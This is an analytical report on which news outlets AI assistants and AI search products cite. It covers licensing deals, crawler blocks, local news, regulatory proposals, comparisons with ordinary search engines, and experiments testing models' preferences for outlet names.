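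The same paper suggests that AI mostly exaggerates an existing hierarchy. When outlets were grouped by owner, countries with more concentrated traffic also tended to have more concentrated AI citations, with a correlation of 0.78. Ownership concentration had a similar correlation with citation concentration, but that correlation fell to 0.35 after controlling for traffic and the number of owners. AI systems amplified the leading owners more in countries with less concentrated media, so countries with a varied press may have the most to lose.

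### France and Germany

Britain does not seem to be a special case. Nielsen mentions a French study by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, which used a somewhat different method and also produced results around the 2,000 threshold.

The sources cited depend on the questions, though. BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026) describes how a firm called The Black Room measured 25,000 searches on Google France. Wikipedia received more citations than all French press titles combined, and the most cited press titles were celebrity and women's magazines. People search for film stars and skincare more than for parliamentary votes, so a ranking based on ordinary searches can differ greatly from one based on news questions. This may also explain why Marie Claire appeared in a British test that included questions about celebrities.

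In Germany, the think tank Agora gave five systems 675 prompts about domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration. A typical prompt asked for the day's latest developments on a topic, with links to sources. *How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, a summary by the German public relations agency Fink & Fuchs, reports 4,811 citations to 554 domains, most of which appeared only occasionally. The agency's totals for the five systems add up to only about 4,570, so its figures are approximate. The agency concludes that companies should invest in media relations, which is the service it sells, but the ranking of outlets is still informative.

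Four of the five systems cited a public broadcaster most often. For AI Overviews and Perplexity it was Tagesschau, for Claude ZDFheute and for Gemini Deutschlandfunk. ChatGPT instead cited Welt.de, a conservative newspaper's site, more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. Welt.de received 382 citations in all, the most of any publisher in the study, so it accounted for at most 49% of ChatGPT's 777 citations.

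Welt belongs to Axel Springer, which has a partnership with OpenAI. Agora's researchers suggest that this may be one reason for the result, and IPPR raised the same possibility about the Guardian.

### Licences, crawler blocks and reputation

An AI system might favour an outlet because the system's owner pays for the outlet's articles, because its crawlers can reach the pages, or because the search index or the model treats the outlet as reputable. The reason matters for policy. If citations depend on licences, prominence is partly for sale. If they depend on access, publishers can opt out, leaving other outlets to be cited instead. The British data can't show which explanation is right, but some cases offer evidence.

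| Outlet and system | Known licence | Access to pages | Answers citing the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian on ChatGPT | Yes | Open under the licence | 58% |
| Guardian on Gemini | None known | Evidently open | 53% |
| Sun on ChatGPT | Yes, through its owner | Unknown | 1% |
| BBC on ChatGPT | No | Blocked | 0% |
| BBC on Gemini | None known | Publishers can opt out | 0% |
| BBC on AI Overviews | None known | No opt-out without affecting search | 52.5% |
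| BBC on Perplexity | No | Blocked, but cited | 36% |

OpenAI pays the Guardian to use its journalism in ChatGPT, in short summaries and extracts with credit. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI responded to the study by saying that it is the only major AI company with partnerships with leading British publishers. If so, Google had no such agreement with the Guardian. Columbia Journalism Review reported a few months before the test that Google's only publicly known news deal was with the Associated Press, although it was trying to recruit about twenty outlets. Yet Gemini cited the Guardian almost as often as ChatGPT did, and gave it a larger share of its news links. Unless Google and the Guardian had an unannounced agreement, the newspaper didn't need a licence to be the most cited news source.

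A licence does not guarantee prominence either. Papaevangelou, Rebillard and Smyrnaios list News Corp, which owns the Sun, among the media groups that signed early deals with OpenAI, yet the Sun appeared in 1% of ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI's system gave every partner a large boost, the Sun should have appeared more often, even though a tabloid may have had less to offer on many of these questions.

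The evidence for a licence effect is stronger in Germany because the other four systems' results differ from ChatGPT's there. But the Welt.de result can't be treated as proof without checking whether Germany's public broadcasters block OpenAI's crawler. If they do, the newspaper could have come first partly because its main rivals were absent.

The BBC is the clearest example of how access affects which outlets AI assistants cite. Its robots.txt file bars AI companies' crawlers, and OpenAI says it respects that choice. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between two Google products, Gemini and AI Overviews. At the time of the test, publishers could keep their pages out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but they couldn't do the same with AI Overviews. The BBC was absent from Gemini and was the top source in AI Overviews. The two products differ in other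 ways, but a poor reputation can't explain that gap.

Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. The BBC had threatened to sue the company in June 2025 for using its content without permission, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many websites, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get round such blocks. Perplexity said that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside firms that do their own crawling, and that it had updated its agreements so that those firms would respect the blocks too. On either account, BBC pages were reaching Perplexity through crawlers that didn't follow the BBC's instructions, which only work if companies choose to honour them.

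The BBC's absence could explain part of the Guardian's lead. We can estimate the size of this effect from AI Overviews, where the BBC had 41% of the news links. Without the BBC, every other outlet's share would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.7. If the runner-up had a quarter of the BBC's share, in line with the average across the four systems, its share would rise from about 10% to 17%. That is still well short of the Guardian's 27% on ChatGPT and 37% on Gemini, so something else was probably helping it.

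Free access is one possible explanation, since the Guardian has no paywall. Fink & Fuchs make the same point about Germany's public broadcasters. But Bridgman and Owen's *AI News Audit* (2026) found that AI models readily covered stories from paywalled Canadian sites and cited the paywalled pages directly, so a paywall may stop human readers without stopping AI systems. The Daily Mail's website is also mostly free, yet the paper didn't appear in ChatGPT's answers.

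The effect of reputation is harder to isolate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the BBC was the second most-cited domain, after Wikipedia, with 62 citations a day. The test's questions came from BBC stories, so this is weak evidence of whether the chatbots prefer the BBC. The Guardian's third place, with 50 citations a day, is more informative because the questions were based on another newsroom's reporting. The chatbots may prefer the Guardian, or they may cite it often because its large free archive covers most of the same events.

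A new deal makes a better test possible. In November 2026, according to Blick's *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026), the newspapers and magazines owned by the luxury group LVMH, including Le Parisien, Les Echos and Paris Match, signed an agreement under which ChatGPT will feature their content with links. Researchers who had been putting the same French news questions to several assistants since before the deal could estimate its effect:

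Effect of the deal = (change in ChatGPT's citation rate for the LVMH titles) − (change in the rate on an assistant with no such deal)

Suppose ChatGPT cited these titles in 4% of its answers before the deal and 12% after it, while Gemini's rate rose from 5% to 7%. The estimated effect of the deal would be 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. Subtracting Gemini's change removes the effect of anything that affected both systems, such as a scoop in Le Parisien. It would not remove the effect of a change to ChatGPT's search in the same month, so the researchers should also follow Le Monde, which already had a deal with OpenAI, and some French titles with no deal.

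Even a clear jump would be ambiguous, because a publisher that signs a deal may lift its crawler block at the same time. The researchers would need to compare the LVMH titles with publishers that let the crawler in without being paid. An early Columbia Journalism Review test of ChatGPT's search included both publishers that blocked the crawler and publishers that allowed it. It used only quotations for which Google or Bing returned the original article in the top three results. This precaution is useful because an article that no search engine can find will go uncited whether or not its publisher has a deal. To test the effect of reputation, researchers would have to change only the outlet's name.

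### Local questions

National outlets compete with each other for citations in AI answers. But a local newspaper may be the only organisation that sends a reporter to a council meeting, and it often competes mainly with the council itself for citations.

*AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) describes a 2026 test by Searchable, a company that helps clients become more visible in AI search. Searchable wrote 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions and sport. It put them to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, AI Overviews and Google's conversational search, AI Mode. The test used 30,000 prompts in total, which implies that each question went to each system three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations to about 10,000 websites. Searchable gains if publishers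 and businesses worry about being invisible to AI, which is a reason to be cautious about how it presents the numbers, but not to dismiss them.

ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. The article also says that on local queries ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%. The two local news figures can't describe the same thing. The 0.9% appears in a passage about ChatGPT citing councils' own updates rather than reporting on them, so it may cover only questions about council business, while the 21.2% covers local questions in general. If so, ChatGPT does use the local press to some extent, but hardly ever for news about the council. Quoting the 0.9% as the local press's share of all local answers probably understates how often ChatGPT cites it.

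Only one local title, Wales Online, was among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources, and it came 18th, behind several national titles, Wikipedia and Facebook. This finding is also weaker than it looks, because a newspaper that covers one town is relevant to only 1% of questions about 100 towns, while a national title could be cited for any of them. Even if ChatGPT cited the right local paper every time, few local papers would make a national top 20. Wales Online covers several of the larger places in Wales, which may be why it made the list. A fairer measure would be how often an answer about a town cites at least one outlet from that town.

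On crime questions, police forces' own websites appeared in 95.9% of answers and made up 57.8% of the sourcing. For many questions, a careful person would want official pages. A council knows when it will close a road and what its planning committee decided, and a police force knows how many burglaries people reported to it. A newspaper article on the same subject may be an out-of-date copy of the official notice.

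Relying on an institution as a source becomes a problem when the question is about its own conduct. Suppose a council votes to close a swimming pool. Its website will probably give the date and the expected savings. A reporter who attended the meeting might add that the council had refurbished the pool two years earlier, that its estimate of the savings had changed since the spring, and that most of the residents who spoke opposed the closure. The council's page could be entirely accurate and still leave someone who read nothing else unaware that the closure was disputed. The same goes for a police force's account of a complaint against its officers. Institutions choose which facts to publish about themselves, and an assistant that relies on their accounts passes on that selection.

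Local papers sometimes report things that the council doesn't yet know. *Local news provision and local public service performance*, a British government study, describes many such cases, drawn from interviews with local journalists and council officials. Most involved small matters such as potholes or rubbish dumped in the street, but a few involved major ones, such as the local causes of homelessness. A slight majority of the officials said that newspapers can make them aware of new issues, and one said that a newspaper had told the council about misinformation that would otherwise have caused a riot. A minority said that local news did not make them more aware of key issues, though some of them still valued it as an early sign of public mood. These are opinions, and officials may be polite about the press when talking to a researcher. Still, an assistant can't get such information from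 a council's website until the council has it.

AI companies are only partly responsible for the lack of local reporting in their answers. *Is local news actually hollowing out?* (Kunova, 2026) discusses a six-year study that found original local reporting declining in the publications of Reach, Britain's biggest local newspaper group. If no journalist attended a council meeting, the council's minutes may be the only source. Searchable's test counts what the assistants cited without checking whether a local report existed, so it can't distinguish answers that left out a local report from answers for which there was none. Finding out would require selecting council decisions that a local paper had covered on a page open to crawlers, and measuring how often the assistants cited that page.

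A rule that favoured anything resembling a local newspaper would also be easy to exploit. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, highlights a site called London News North, which ran a story about a school becoming flats for older people. The school was in Enfield, Connecticut, rather than Enfield in north London, and the story appeared to come from an American newspaper. An official source would be much better than a site like this.

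Other imitations are deliberate. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. In 19 responses, about half the total, ChatGPT cited a network of sites that look like local newspapers and promote Democratic candidates. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR could not find out who runs the network. A town without a real newspaper is an easy target because the imitation has no local competition.

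### Remedies proposed in Britain

IPPR wants standardised "nutrition labels" on AI news answers to show users where an answer came from and how the system selected its sources. Bridgman and Owen's Canadian audit suggests that part of this would be easy to provide. Only 28% of the responses named a Canadian source in the text, but the rate rose to between 74 and 97% when the researchers asked the models to name the outlet. Naming sources would not be enough, because ChatGPT's users could see the link to the Guardian but had no way of knowing that the BBC was unavailable or that OpenAI had paid the Guardian. A label would also have to disclose licences and blocks. In January 2026 the labels were a think tank's recommendation, with no legal force.

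Its second proposal is to make AI companies pay for the news they use through collective licences that cover a wide range of publishers, so that each company doesn't just sign up a few famous titles. Powell and Jung worry that if licensed publications become more prominent, smaller and local publishers will lose out, because they are less likely to get deals. Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, had already observed that local newsrooms were largely missing from such agreements. A collective licence would get money to small publishers, but it would not oblige an assistant to cite them, so a local paper could be paid and still never appear in answers about its own council.

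OpenAI replied that it already has partnerships and that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources. The publishers' main concern was copyright law. Owen Meredith, chief executive of the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, argued that weakening it would deprive publishers of payment for the journalism that keeps AI accurate and up to date. He wanted ministers to rule out any new exception for text and data mining, which would let AI companies copy published work without the owner's permission.

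French experience suggests that a voluntary scheme would struggle. Papaevangelou and colleagues report that French publishers' associations approached OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Perplexity, Alphabet and Meta about payment for AI uses. Alphabet and Meta did not take up the offer, even though they already had agreements with the main French media organisations for other purposes. IPPR suggested an independent taskforce to help with collective licensing in Britain, but it couldn't make companies negotiate.

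The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has designated Google as having "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set rules for how the company behaves. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews without losing their place in search results. Google responded that it was exploring such a control, and the Search Console setting for generative features now appears to offer it.

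A decision on payment is unlikely before 2027, because the CMA said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to do more about fair terms. Meredith called for swift action instead, arguing that Google was using its dominance to make publishers supply its AI products for free. The publishers' case for speed is that a right to withdraw is worth little to a newspaper that can't afford to use it, while the CMA's case for waiting is that the right may itself change what Google is willing to pay. Both are plausible, and both depend on how many large publishers would withdraw.

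IPPR also recommends public funding for independent news, including a public-interest AI news service led by the BBC. That would give people an assistant that can use the BBC's journalism with the BBC's consent. But it would add little variety if it mostly cited the BBC, which already has 41% of the news links in AI Overviews. Much would depend on whether the service had to cite other newsrooms, including local ones, and whether it paid them.

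That proposal is in tension with the CMA's. An opt-out gives publishers more bargaining power with Google, but the public loses a source each time a publisher opts out. If the BBC had blocked AI Overviews as it blocks ChatGPT, Google would have needed another source for 32 of the 61 answers in IPPR's test.

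## AI search compared with Google and Bing

To find out whether AI search has changed which sources people see, Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode with the first page of ordinary results on Google and Bing, using the same 55,936 queries. The queries were based on American trends from July and August 2025. About 13,000 were trending keywords from Google and X, another 40,500 were related questions that Google suggested for those keywords, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora. Entertainment accounted for 27% of the queries and sport for 17%, so the averages may not hold for subjects such as medicine.

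### Fewer sources in each answer

On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains, while a page of search results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%. Judging by their citation totals, both gave about five or six links when they did cite, so Grok's low average comes mostly from answers without links.

A shorter list of sources can contain nearly as much information as a longer one. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries on Google and five AI systems and used a language model to identify the concepts that came up for each query. Google's top ten results covered 78% of the concepts on average, and the AI systems covered 71% to 78%. Google's first five results were usually enough for high coverage.

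Readers of AI answers do see less of the disagreement between sources. For a separate set of yes-or-no questions, Kirsten and colleagues had a model label each of Google's top ten results as yes, no or mixed. All ten labels matched for only 16% of the questions. One stray result was enough to prevent a match, but someone who scanned the page would usually have seen some variety. The AI systems gave a single verdict, which was a plain yes or no about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked again five minutes later, 9% to 27% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system, a change that someone who asked only once would not see.

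Users may also not see all the links that an AI system supplies. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 9.2 sources per AI Overview, slightly more than the 8.8 on Google's ordinary results page. But Google automatically displays only three of the AI Overview's sources, and users have to click to see the rest.

### More variety across all answers

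When Zhang and colleagues pooled all the queries, each AI system had a lower Gini index than Google and Bing, meaning it spread its citations more evenly over the domains it cited. But most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

| System | Citations recorded | Gini significantly lower than Google's? | Gini significantly lower than Bing's? | Median popularity rank of domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
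| Grok | 62,420 | Yes | Yes | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 182,541 | Yes | Yes | 3,805 |
| ChatGPT | 206,590 | Yes | No | 713 |
| Perplexity | 280,699 | No | No | 1,362 |
| AI Mode | 414,524 | No | No | 1,809 |
| Copilot | 1,029,015 | No | No | 3,912 |
| Google | – | – | – | 746 |
| Bing | – | – | – | 2,412 |

To test the differences, the researchers redrew the queries at random 1,000 times and recalculated the index each time. Five of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant, but one of them, ChatGPT against Google (p = 0.026), would not remain so after a standard correction for running twelve tests.

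The three systems with significant differences also have the fewest citations, which makes the result suspect. The index has a lower maximum when there are fewer citations per domain, so these systems would tend to score low whatever their preferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the results for Gemini and Grok. Redrawing the queries doesn't help, because every new sample has just as few citations. A fairer test would randomly sample the same number of citations from each system before calculating the index.

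The ranking of the systems by concentration also changes from one study to another. In the 2026 audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, Copilot had the lowest Gini index, and Gemini's (0.595) was higher than Perplexity's (0.563). But Perplexity's top 25 domains received 31.6% of its citations, the largest share for any of the systems.

In Zhang's data, 37% of all domains appeared only in AI results, 38% in both AI and search results, and 25% only in search results. The 37% is the other sign of variety in the data, but the comparison pools six AI systems against two search engines, and six systems of any kind would probably find more sites than two. Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the AI citations.

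Search tools often return different sources from one another. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports that AI systems' sources overlapped little with Google's top ten results on consumer questions. But Grossman and colleagues found that Google's ordinary results differed more from Bing's than from those of Google's own AI products. They scored the similarity of ranked lists of pages from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top results. Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 against its AI Overviews, 0.21 against Gemini and, in a smaller sample, 0.14 against Bing.

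The same study has the best evidence that the extra variety is real. Google's results page, its AI Overviews and Gemini all gave a similar number of sources per query, between 8.8 and 9.7, but the results page drew on the fewest different sources overall.

### One reader's sources and everyone's sources

An AI system can give each reader fewer sources than a search engine and still use more sources in total, if its sources vary more from one question to the next. Suppose people ask 100 questions. For each one, a search engine lists the same eight big general sites, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and two specialist sites that appear for no other question. An AI system cites the same big site every time, plus three specialist sites that it cites for no other question. The search engine then lists ten sites per question and 208 in total, while the AI system cites four per question and 301 in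 total.

| | Search engine | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sites per question | 10 | 4 |
| Different sites across 100 questions | 8 + 200 = 208 | 1 + 300 = 301 |
| Gini index | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Largest site's share of all citations | 10% | 25% |

Each reader of the AI answers has six fewer sites to compare, although the system uses 93 more across all questions. The number of sites per question determines whether a reader can check one source against another, while the totals better indicate how many institutions are included overall. Even those totals can mislead, because in this example the AI system has a lower Gini index but a more dominant top site.

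Wikipedia's position is a real case of this kind. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 questions to Google and to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search. Wikipedia appeared in 81% of Google's result pages and in only 49% of the model's answers. But the model typically cited three sources, while Google listed nine or ten. Wikipedia therefore had roughly 16% of the model's citations, compared with about 9% of Google's results. It reached fewer readers, and those it did reach had fewer other sources beside it. (The questions come from a Google dataset built around Wikipedia pages, so Wikipedia probably appears less often in everyday searches.)

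Variety can also come from giving different people different sources for the same question. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice. Of all the pages Gemini returned across the two runs, an average of 46% appeared in both, compared with 78% for Google's ordinary results. Two people asking the same question would together see about 13 distinct pages on Gemini and about 10 on Google, but neither would know what the other had seen.

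Citations can still be concentrated within a single topic, as they were for British news. Yang notes that earlier audits had found a few popular outlets dominating the news in ordinary search too.

There are at least two likely reasons why AI systems reach more obscure sites. One is query fan-out, because narrow queries find pages that a broad one would miss. The other is that many famous sites block AI systems. Grossman and colleagues list 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited. All of them block Google-Extended, the name a site can list in its robots.txt file to keep Gemini out. Even after the researchers accounted for blocking, Gemini and AI Overviews were still less likely than ordinary Google to use popular sites.

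### Popularity, credibility and politics

Zhang and colleagues measured popularity with Tranco, which combines several estimates of web traffic into one ranking, with the most visited site at number 1. They conclude that every AI system except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular domains than the search engines. The medians in the table support this for Google but not Bing. Perplexity's and AI Mode's median domains were more popular than Bing's, and Grok's was about as popular. Only Copilot's and Gemini's median domains were clearly less popular than those of both search engines. About half of the domains had no Tranco rank, so these figures leave out the most obscure sites.

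Studies disagree on whether AI Overviews favor popular sites more than Google's ordinary results do. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites more often than ordinary results did, and to little-visited sites less often. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse, but by a small margin, with 36.5% of AI Overview sources coming from the top 1,000 sites, against 37.8% for ordinary results. Aral and colleagues used a different popularity list, from the technology company Cisco, and searched from 243 countries, and either choice could have reversed such a small gap. The gap was much wider for the first source listed, which came from a top-1,000 site for 52.7% of queries on ordinary Google, 40% in AI Overviews and 32.6% on Gemini.

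To measure credibility, Zhang and colleagues converted Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to a scale from −10 to 10. Bing scored highest, Gemini scored lowest, and four of the other AI systems fell between Bing and Google. This order is weak evidence of which systems cite more credible sources, because the ratings covered between 9 and 29% of each system's domains, and Wikipedia, which scored −0.9, made up almost a third of all rated citations. Bing's high score came largely from links to bing.com, which is rated 6.3 and accounted for 28% of its rated citations. Gemini's low score came largely from Wikipedia, which accounted for 41%. The scores therefore depend heavily on how often each system cites Wikipedia, though few people would consider a link to Bing's own website a better source than Wikipedia.

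Two other comparisons suggest that AI search cites slightly less credible sources than ordinary search does. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated opponents were known for, 10.6% of the rated sources in Google's ordinary results had a medium or low credibility rating. The figure was 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15% for Gemini, which relied more than Google Search did on the fan site Fandom and on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

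The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems favour official institutions. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary Google to cite government and educational sites. Huang and colleagues found that government and institutional sources had similar shares on GPT-4o-mini, AI Overviews and ordinary Google, at around 7 to 9%. Their data showed a much bigger difference for social media and forums, which made up 13.4% of Google's results but 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations. GPT-4o-mini relied more on encyclopedias and other reference works, which made up 27.3% of its citations and about 10% of Google's results.

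The sources cited by the six AI systems in Zhang's study leaned left on average, as did those from Google and Bing. Gemini had a longer left tail than most, with 6.4% of its rated domains scoring below −5 on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral because only 16% of its answers had sources with an average score of exactly zero. But an average of 0.1 fails that test just as an average of 8 does, so the test doesn't measure how far Grok leaned or in which direction. Grok also usually cited nothing, so the result depends on a small minority of its answers.

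### From retrieved pages to cited pages

Zhang and colleagues could see only the sources that the systems displayed. The conversations donated to Amani and colleagues for their study of conversational search also include the URLs that each search returned, so the study can show which of them the systems left out.

| Company's assistant | Share of retrieved addresses cited in users' conversations | Share cited in the controlled test |
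|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Claude | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| Grok | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 34.1% | Not available |

Every assistant left most of the pages it retrieved uncited. Grok's citation rate was 14 times as high in the controlled test as in the donated conversations. The test used a newer model and xAI's developer interface instead of the public app, so either change could explain the difference. Strauss and colleagues had already found large differences between models on identical queries, with models adding between 1.9 and 4.5 citations for every ten additional relevant pages they visited.

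The assistants favoured the more popular of the sites they retrieved, but the domains with the highest Tranco ranks were in addresses that weren't in the search results. The assistants had apparently supplied these from memory. This finding depends mainly on ChatGPT, which cited 8,930 such addresses, about 5% of its citations. Wikipedia dominated them. Grok had only a handful, and DeepSeek's data can't show whether it had any. Claude was an exception, because the sites it cited from memory were about as popular as those it cited from search results, and they included company sites such as those of Salesforce and Asus.

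Web addresses that AI assistants give from memory usually work. On ChatGPT, 89% of these addresses led to a live page, and the researchers classed only 1% as invented. But the address a model gives may just be the one that appeared most often with the subject in its training data, which would help to explain why Wikipedia is cited so often.

A high Tranco rank indicates popularity rather than reliability. Wikipedia gets far more visitors than Cambridge University Press, but it scores −0.9 on the credibility scale in Zhang's study, while cambridge.org scores 8.3. Tranco also ranks whole domains, so a careless post on Reddit gets the same rank as a careful one. A preference for popular sites could lead an assistant toward or away from reliable institutions, depending on which sites the public visits.

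### Whether AI search favours popular sites

An AI system can cite less popular sites than Google lists and still favour the more popular of the sites it retrieves. Take the percentage of pages that come from the 1,000 most popular sites, and the two comparisons fit together as follows:

Cited − Google = (Retrieved − Google) + (Cited − Retrieved)

Suppose popular sites account for 40% of Google's results, 25% of the pages an AI system retrieves and 32% of the pages it cites. Their share falls 15 points between Google's results and the retrieved pages, then rises 7 points between the retrieved and cited pages, for a net fall of 8. A study like Zhang's would report the net fall and conclude that the system favours obscure sites, while a study like Amani's would report the 7-point rise and conclude that it favours popular ones.

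Neither study measured the middle term, the −15. Some indirect evidence suggests that AI systems draw on sites beyond Google's first page. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing even from its top 100. But a site outside Google's top 100 for a particular query can still be popular.

The two studies also cover mostly different systems. Only ChatGPT and Grok appear in both, and the results for ChatGPT don't conflict, since its median domain in Zhang's data was slightly more popular than Google's. Kirsten and colleagues found the same for OpenAI's GPT-4o when it could decide whether to search, with a median rank of 1,124 against 2,352 for Google. Zhang's figures for Grok come from the 18% of answers that cited anything. The explanation in the equation may well be right for Gemini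 and Copilot, which cited the least popular sites, but Amani and colleagues didn't study either of them.

The researchers could add the missing comparison with Google for the models they did study by running their 1,000 test prompts through Google and looking up the results in the same Tranco list. But people don't search Google the way they talk to ChatGPT. Nearly 80% of the prompts in the donated conversations have more than 20 words, so the researchers would first have to shorten them into searches, and their choice of words would affect which sites Google returned.

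## Experiments that change the outlet's name on the same story

An assistant might cite a Guardian article because it answered the question best, or because the model favours articles with the Guardian's name on them. These explanations can't be distinguished using citation counts alone, since the model sees every article with its real outlet's name.

Researchers isolate the effect of an outlet's name by showing a model the same text under different names. If the model picks a story more often when it is attributed to the BBC than to Newsmax, the wording can't be the reason. Researchers also have to show the stories in both orders, because models often favour an item for its position in a list. Any remaining difference is a source preference, a tendency to favour information because of the publisher's name.

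### Stories with the same meaning

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six companies on news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. For the news test, a version of GPT-4o wrote 25 pairs of short news stories, each pair about the same event, such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. The researchers labelled the two stories with different outlets' names, drawn from 20 outlets each on the left, centre and right. They then asked each model to act as a veteran editor and choose which story to publish, judging by journalistic standards. The journal test put different names on two paraphrases of the same abstract, and the shop test offered the same product at the same price from different shops.

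An outlet's score is the percentage of its comparisons that it won:

Preference percentage = 100 × (comparisons won) ÷ (comparisons entered)

A model with no source preference would choose each outlet about 50% of the time. A model that always chose the higher outlet in a strict ranking would choose the 60 outlets at rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. The table shows how close the models came to that spread when they ranked outlet names alone and when they chose between stories.

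| Model | Parameters (billions) | Spread when ranking names | Spread when choosing stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 | 28 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 28 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 29 | 21 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 27 | 18 |
| Phi-4 | 14.7 | 29 | 20 |
| Ministral | 8.0 | 28 | 17 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12.2 | 29 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Unknown | 29 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Unknown | 29 | 18 |

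Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. The Llama and Qwen models fit this pattern well, and the Phi models fit it slightly. But the larger Mistral model had a weaker preference than the smaller one when choosing stories, and GPT-4.1 mini had a weaker one than nano. Later training also affects the preference. DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's own version started from the same base model, but DeepSeek's had a spread of only 4 points on the stories, while Meta's had 19. All of these models are small or superseded, so the figures are a poor guide to how strong the preference is in the assistants people use now.

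Where models had strong preferences, they largely agreed on the ranking, even across companies. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same web text. In Yang's data, however, OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's systems cited quite different outlets. If the models behind those systems also rank outlets alike, most of that difference must come from other factors, such as search indexes, crawler blocks and licences.

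### Stated and revealed preferences

When the researchers asked which of two outlets had higher standards, most models gave something close to a strict ranking. Outlet names had less effect when the models also had stories to read. The order of preference could also change, by an amount that varied widely between models and types of source. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, favoured accounts with fewer followers when it ranked follower counts alone, but gave more weight to higher counts when it chose between stories. Asking an assistant which sources it trusts is therefore a poor way to find out which ones it will use.

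Preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on a health paper, but only 19% of the time when it was on a computer vision paper. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A single list of "trusted sources" or an audit that pooled every subject would not show this variation. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many subjects.

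Some of the exceptions look more like deference to prestige. The general science journal *PNAS* ranked highly in every field. For papers on computational linguistics, models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist workshop on machine translation.

### The AllSides experiment

Different outlets' articles about the same event usually also differ in content, so Khan and colleagues also used real articles from AllSides, a website that puts left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of an event side by side. A model received one article from each group about the same event and chose which to publish. The paper's main text gives 3,855 events, but its appendix gives 3,855 articles, which would make 1,285 events. The researchers balanced the order of the articles and ran six conditions, three of which were swaps.

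| Condition | What the model received | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Sources hidden | Titles and text only | The choice based on the articles themselves |
| Sources shown | The same, with the real outlets' names | Against "hidden": the effect of adding the names |
| Sources swapped (three versions) | Names exchanged between two of the three groups | Against "shown": whether the choice follows the name or the article |
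| Instruction not to be biased | Real names, plus an instruction to disregard preconceptions about outlets | Against "shown": whether the model can set the names aside when told to |

Adding the names changed the larger models' choices substantially, mostly in favour of left-leaning and centrist outlets. After the names were swapped, these models would still choose a right-leaning article if it carried a left-leaning or centrist name. They broadly favoured the outlets that had done well with the invented stories. The smaller models in each family chose more evenly.

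Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, ran a similar experiment that comes closer to AI search. They took 1,340 events from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and had five models answer a question about the event with citations. Human raters considered the two articles equally relevant in 94% of a sample of 50 pairs. The researchers measured the tilt as:

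Tilt = 100 × (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

The scores ranged from about 5 for the smaller Qwen model to 11 for the larger one, with GPT-4o at 9. A score of 9 means about 55 citations to left-leaning outlets for every 45 to right-leaning ones. That tilt is much smaller than the one in Yang's data on real citations, where left-leaning outlets outnumbered right-leaning ones by at least 19 to 1. The models and labels differ, but the gap suggests that when a model can choose equally from both sides, its source preference produces only a fraction of the tilt seen in practice. The rest probably depends on which articles the model receives.

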